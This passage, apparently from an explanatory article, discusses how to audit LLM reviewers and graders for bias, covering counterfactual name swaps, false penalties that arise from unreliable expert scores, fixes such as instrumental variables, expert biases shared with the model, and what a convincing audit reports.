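| Gayed | Human score band | First language | Human score band | Gemma 3 27B with extra training, 2025 | 0.21 to 0.33 points out of 5 between two regions | Whether the essays differ in quality within bands |
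| Zhou, Resck and colleagues | Content of about 400 answers | Language | Same answer, other language | Ten, mostly 2024 and 2025 | About 0.5 points out of 5 | Whether good answers gain too |
| The cancelled humanities grants | The question | The grant | None | ChatGPT in 2025, version unknown | About 760 of 1,162 grants flagged | Whether the wording or the model caused the flags |
| Biswas and colleagues | The reviewing system | The paper | Questionnaires | GPT-5, 2025 | No bias measured | Whether reviews differ by topic or author |

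Swapping universities produced some of the smallest effects. The editor's prestige penalty in *Prestige over merit* was 0.08 standard deviations, while Gayed's model scored German speakers 0.89 standard deviations above Korean speakers whose essays human raters had placed in the same bands. The larger gap is not necessarily the larger bias, because the papers were identical but the essays may have differed in quality. Gaps can still be large when the content is the same, as when the reward models scored answers translated into Greek more than one standard deviation above the English versions.

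### Why a name is easier to test than a topic

When an auditor changes only the university listed on a paper and subtracts one version's score from the other's, the paper's quality cancels out, so the auditor doesn't need to measure it. Subtracting a survey's score from a laboratory study's score leaves differences in both quality and bias. The auditor then has to estimate quality separately, usually from expert scores, and any error in that estimate can end up in the estimate of bias.

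Researchers who study real submissions have the same problem with universities. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), a study of human reviewing at ICLR, notes that higher scores for prestigious institutions could come from bias or from better papers. It therefore controlled for reviewers' scores and examined the final decisions. Papers from top-ten institutions were still more likely to be accepted, with most of the effect coming from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell.

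### An audit of qualitative research

An auditor could use a similar method to test whether a model marks down qualitative research, such as interview studies. Suppose experts and a model both score 1,000 health papers from 1 to 4, and half of the papers are qualitative. The auditor then fits a regression to predict the model's score:

model's score = a + b × expert score + c × Q

Q is 1 for a qualitative paper and 0 for any other. For example, the estimates might be a = 1.2, b = 0.6 and c = −0.12.

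The constant a is the predicted score for a non-qualitative paper with an expert score of zero. No paper can score zero, so a has no meaning on its own and only sets the height of the line.

The coefficient b measures how much the model's scores rise with expert scores among papers of the same kind. When b is 0.6 and experts rate one interview study a point above another, the model tends to rate it 0.6 points higher. A value below 1 can mean that the model bunches its scores together or that the expert scores are imprecise.

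The auditor wants the coefficient c, which compares qualitative papers with other papers that have the same expert score. At an expert score of 3.0, the equation predicts 1.2 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 3.0 for a non-qualitative paper and 2.88 for a qualitative one. The auditor would probably conclude that the model deducts 0.12 points from qualitative papers.

### How fair experts can create a false penalty

That conclusion can be wrong even if both the model and the experts are fair. Suppose the qualitative papers in this sample are weaker, averaging 2.7 in quality compared with 3.0 for the others. The model gives every paper exactly the score it deserves. The experts favour neither kind of paper, but they make random errors.

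Classical test theory, which *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) applies to essay marking, usually assumes that each rater's score is a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true scores. In this example, reliability is 0.6 within each kind of paper, so 40% of the variation among the expert scores of qualitative papers comes from error.

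Among the papers that the experts gave 3.0, the non-qualitative ones have an average quality of 3.0. That score is the average for non-qualitative papers, so the experts overrated about as many of these papers as they underrated. For qualitative papers, 3.0 is 0.3 points above average. Some of the qualitative papers given 3.0 are that good, and others are ordinary papers that the experts happened to overrate. On average, only 60% of the extra 0.3 points reflects quality, so their quality is 2.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 2.88.

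The model gives them 2.88, which is correct. But the regression compares them with other papers that have the same expert score and finds a penalty of 0.12:

false penalty = 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.12

More generally, the false penalty equals the real difference in quality multiplied by one minus the reliability. It always falls on the group with the lower average quality, which is often the group people suspect the model of treating unfairly. The same error can also hide a bias. If the qualitative papers were 0.3 points better than the others and the model unfairly deducted 0.12 points from them, the regression would find no penalty.

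A larger sample doesn't help, because the error isn't due to chance. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each kind of paper, the false penalty in a sample of 1,000 is about six standard errors from zero. *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) warns that tests of this kind produce too many false positives and credits Cochran and Rubin with calculating the size of the error in 1973. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) describes the same problem in economics, where error in a control variable "leaks into" the estimate of interest.

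The formula uses the reliability within each kind of paper. Reliability across all papers can be higher, because it also counts the difference between the two kinds as true variation. If the two kinds differed by a full point, the overall reliability in this example would be 0.75, but the reliability to use in the formula would still be 0.6.

Even a reliability of 0.6 may be too high for conference reviews. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between human reviewers, which is also the reliability of a single review if reviewers' errors are independent. The average of four such reviews would have a reliability of about 0.39, and a quality gap of 0.3 would then produce a false penalty of 0.18.

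Imprecise reviewer scores could also explain part of the advantage in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, but only a small part if paper quality differed little between higher- and lower-ranked institutions. The paper found no meaningful trend between an institution's rank and its papers' average scores.

### Ways to remove the false penalty

The most obvious remedy is to ask more experts. If one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.6 and the experts' errors are independent, averaging their scores raises reliability as follows.

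| Experts per paper | Reliability of their average | False penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) describes a set of French essays in which each rater contributed at most about a tenth of the final score, instead of the usual half. Few journals could find ten or so experts for every paper.

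A simpler method is to compare averages instead of running a regression. In the example, the experts and the model both score qualitative papers 0.3 points below the others, so the difference between the gaps is correctly zero. The standardised mean difference used in essay testing also compares averages. But comparing averages fails if the model bunches its scores. A model that halved every paper's distance from 3.0 would score the qualitative papers only 0.15 points lower on average, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it favoured them.

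*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) uses both approaches. Its overall score difference relates the gap between machine and human scores to pupils' backgrounds. Its conditional score difference also accounts for the human score, which makes this second measure prone to the false penalty. If the two measures disagree, the auditor should suspect expert error or bunching before suspecting bias.

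The best solution needs only two experts to score each paper independently. The auditor uses expert B's score and the kind of paper to predict expert A's score, then puts that prediction into the main regression in place of A's score. If B gave a qualitative paper 3.0, the predicted score is 2.88. The model's average for such papers is also 2.88, so the penalty disappears. This also works for a model that bunches its scores.

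Economists call expert B's score an instrument, and *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) discusses the method as a remedy for measurement error. If a second score for every paper is too expensive, the auditor can get one for a random subset, estimate the reliability from it and adjust the remaining scores. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (2018) tested such a correction on simulated subsets of 25 to 400 cases and found that how well the correction worked depended on the subset's size.

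Both methods fail if the experts' errors are related. Two reviewers who have discussed a paper, or who both know that it appeared in a famous journal, may overrate it together. Their agreement then makes the scores look more reliable than they are.

### Experts who share the bias

Adding more experts will not reveal a bias that they share with the model. The next table gives four situations in the same invented audit. Each number is the score for qualitative papers minus the score for the other papers.

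| Situation | Real difference in quality | Experts' bias | Model's bias | Regression result | Result after correcting for expert error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is fair | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Experts and model share a bias | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Only the model is biased | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Only the experts are biased | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.18 | +0.30 |

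The top two rows have identical scores, with the experts and the model both rating qualitative papers 0.3 points lower on average. Correcting for expert error gives the right answer if the papers are weaker, but hides the whole bias if they are not. In the bottom row, a fair model seems to favour qualitative research because the experts undervalue it.

Thelwall defines quality as the typical expert score, which does not solve this problem because a prejudice that most experts hold then becomes part of the correct score.

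*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends checking whether human raters agree with one another as closely within each subgroup as they do overall. This would show whether experts agree less on qualitative papers, but not whether they undervalue them, because experts who share a prejudice can still agree.

To detect a shared bias, the auditor needs evidence that does not depend on those experts' overall scores. One option is to plant equally serious flaws in both kinds of paper and compare how many points the model deducts. Another is to take studies that combined interviews with a survey and write two abstracts for each, one beginning with the interviews and the other with the survey. Because the study stays the same, this comes close to a counterfactual swap. But it tests only the emphasis on a method, so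 a model that passes might still undervalue studies that consist entirely of interviews.

### Why audits disagree

Some audits reach different conclusions because they tested different models, many of them old or small. Size does not reliably predict bias. Sajeva and Merialdo tested four models and found that the smallest, Llama 3 8B, was the least affected by information about the author. But in the nine-model audit, the hard ratings of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally close to neutral. We can't safely predict from either result how a leading model of late 2026 behaves.

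The invented authors are also unlike real ones. *Prestige over merit* and the nine-model audit gave every paper a single author from a single university, but most real papers in these fields have several authors, often from different institutions. Nobody knows whether a model responds to the first author listed, the last or the most famous. An evaluator might also react less to an obscure university when it is one of five listed.

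The choice of papers also matters. *Prestige over merit* used only published articles and predicts that the penalty will persist, and perhaps widen, among weaker submissions. The nine-model audit gives this prediction only modest support. The stronger universities' lead in hard ratings was larger on rejected papers for six of the nine models, but never by more than 2.5 percentage points.

Sajeva and Merialdo had a different problem, because many abstracts got top marks before the models saw any information about the author. To leave room for scores to change, their detailed analysis used the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts for impressive CVs and famous names, and the highest-scoring tenth for unimpressive CVs. But extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle after almost any change to a prompt, so some of the same pattern would appear even if the CVs contained nothing relevant. Their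 averages across all abstracts avoid this problem, but the detailed analysis needed a neutral CV to show how much of the effect came from it.

A study of a few hundred papers would usually miss a gap of 1.7 percentage points in acceptance rates. An experiment that Daniel von Wedel and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2024 detected a gap of that size with 232,500 reviews produced by a model. The model accepted 38.4% of submissions with a top-tier affiliation and 36.7% with a low-tier one, according to *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026).

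The same experiment shows why the comparison group matters. The acceptance rate was 40.0% when no affiliation was given. An auditor who compared only this anonymous version with the top-tier version would have concluded that the model penalised prestige.

Most of these audits also used only one wording for each task, so nobody knows, for example, whether a friendlier prompt would have changed the gap in the nine-model audit. Repeated runs of the same prompt measure only the random error under that wording. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) similarly criticizes studies of LLM scoring for comparing models but not different ways of setting up the same model.

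Win rates can make similar effects look very different. In the simulated conference, model-written papers won 72% of untied pairs with an average lead of only 0.28 points. This small lead produced a high win rate because the scores were close together. If the differences between paired papers follow a bell curve, a 72% win rate implies that their standard deviation was about half a point. With a standard deviation of two points, the same average lead would produce a win rate of only 56%. Soft ratings can make even smaller leads count as wins.

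Acceptance rates have the same weakness. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found gaps of up to 43 percentage points between languages, but they set the cut-off at the median score, where scores often cluster.

### What a convincing audit reports

Several publications from 2026 propose standards for parts of this work. *Review the Code, Not the Story* recommends hiding authors' details by default and making counterfactual swaps routine in AI-assisted review. Under *GUEST*, a set of guidelines for AI tools that help with systematic literature reviews, evaluators should choose suitable comparators, report biases, declare financial interests and publish null results.

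*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) proposes a common test of review quality and applies it to 12 reviewing systems, using 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. An LLM judges most of the criticisms, and the researchers compared its judgements with a person's on only one paper. A common test would make systems easier to compare, but the LLM judge could share the biases of the systems it assesses.

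The American testing standards require reports of measurement error at several score levels, unless there is evidence that the error is constant. The same rule suits LLM evaluators, whose accuracy can vary with the quality of the work. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) found that errors were concentrated among middling answers, while models were much better at recognising fully right and fully wrong ones. An audit that uses only excellent and terrible papers could therefore miss the errors that decide borderline cases.

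None of the eight cases reports everything on this list:

- the exact model version, settings and dates, as *Prestige over merit* does, and the full prompts
- results under several wordings of the prompt
- the number of different papers, as well as the number of responses
- the average difference in points and in standard deviations, with a margin of error, next to any win rate
- the effect of a neutral change, such as replacing one famous university with another
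- results for papers near the cut-off, and how many decisions change in each direction
- for comparisons between topics, who the experts were, how reliable their scores are within each topic, and the result before and after correcting for their errors
- human scores for the same papers under the same changes
- every test the researchers ran, including those that found nothing, with a multiple-testing correction
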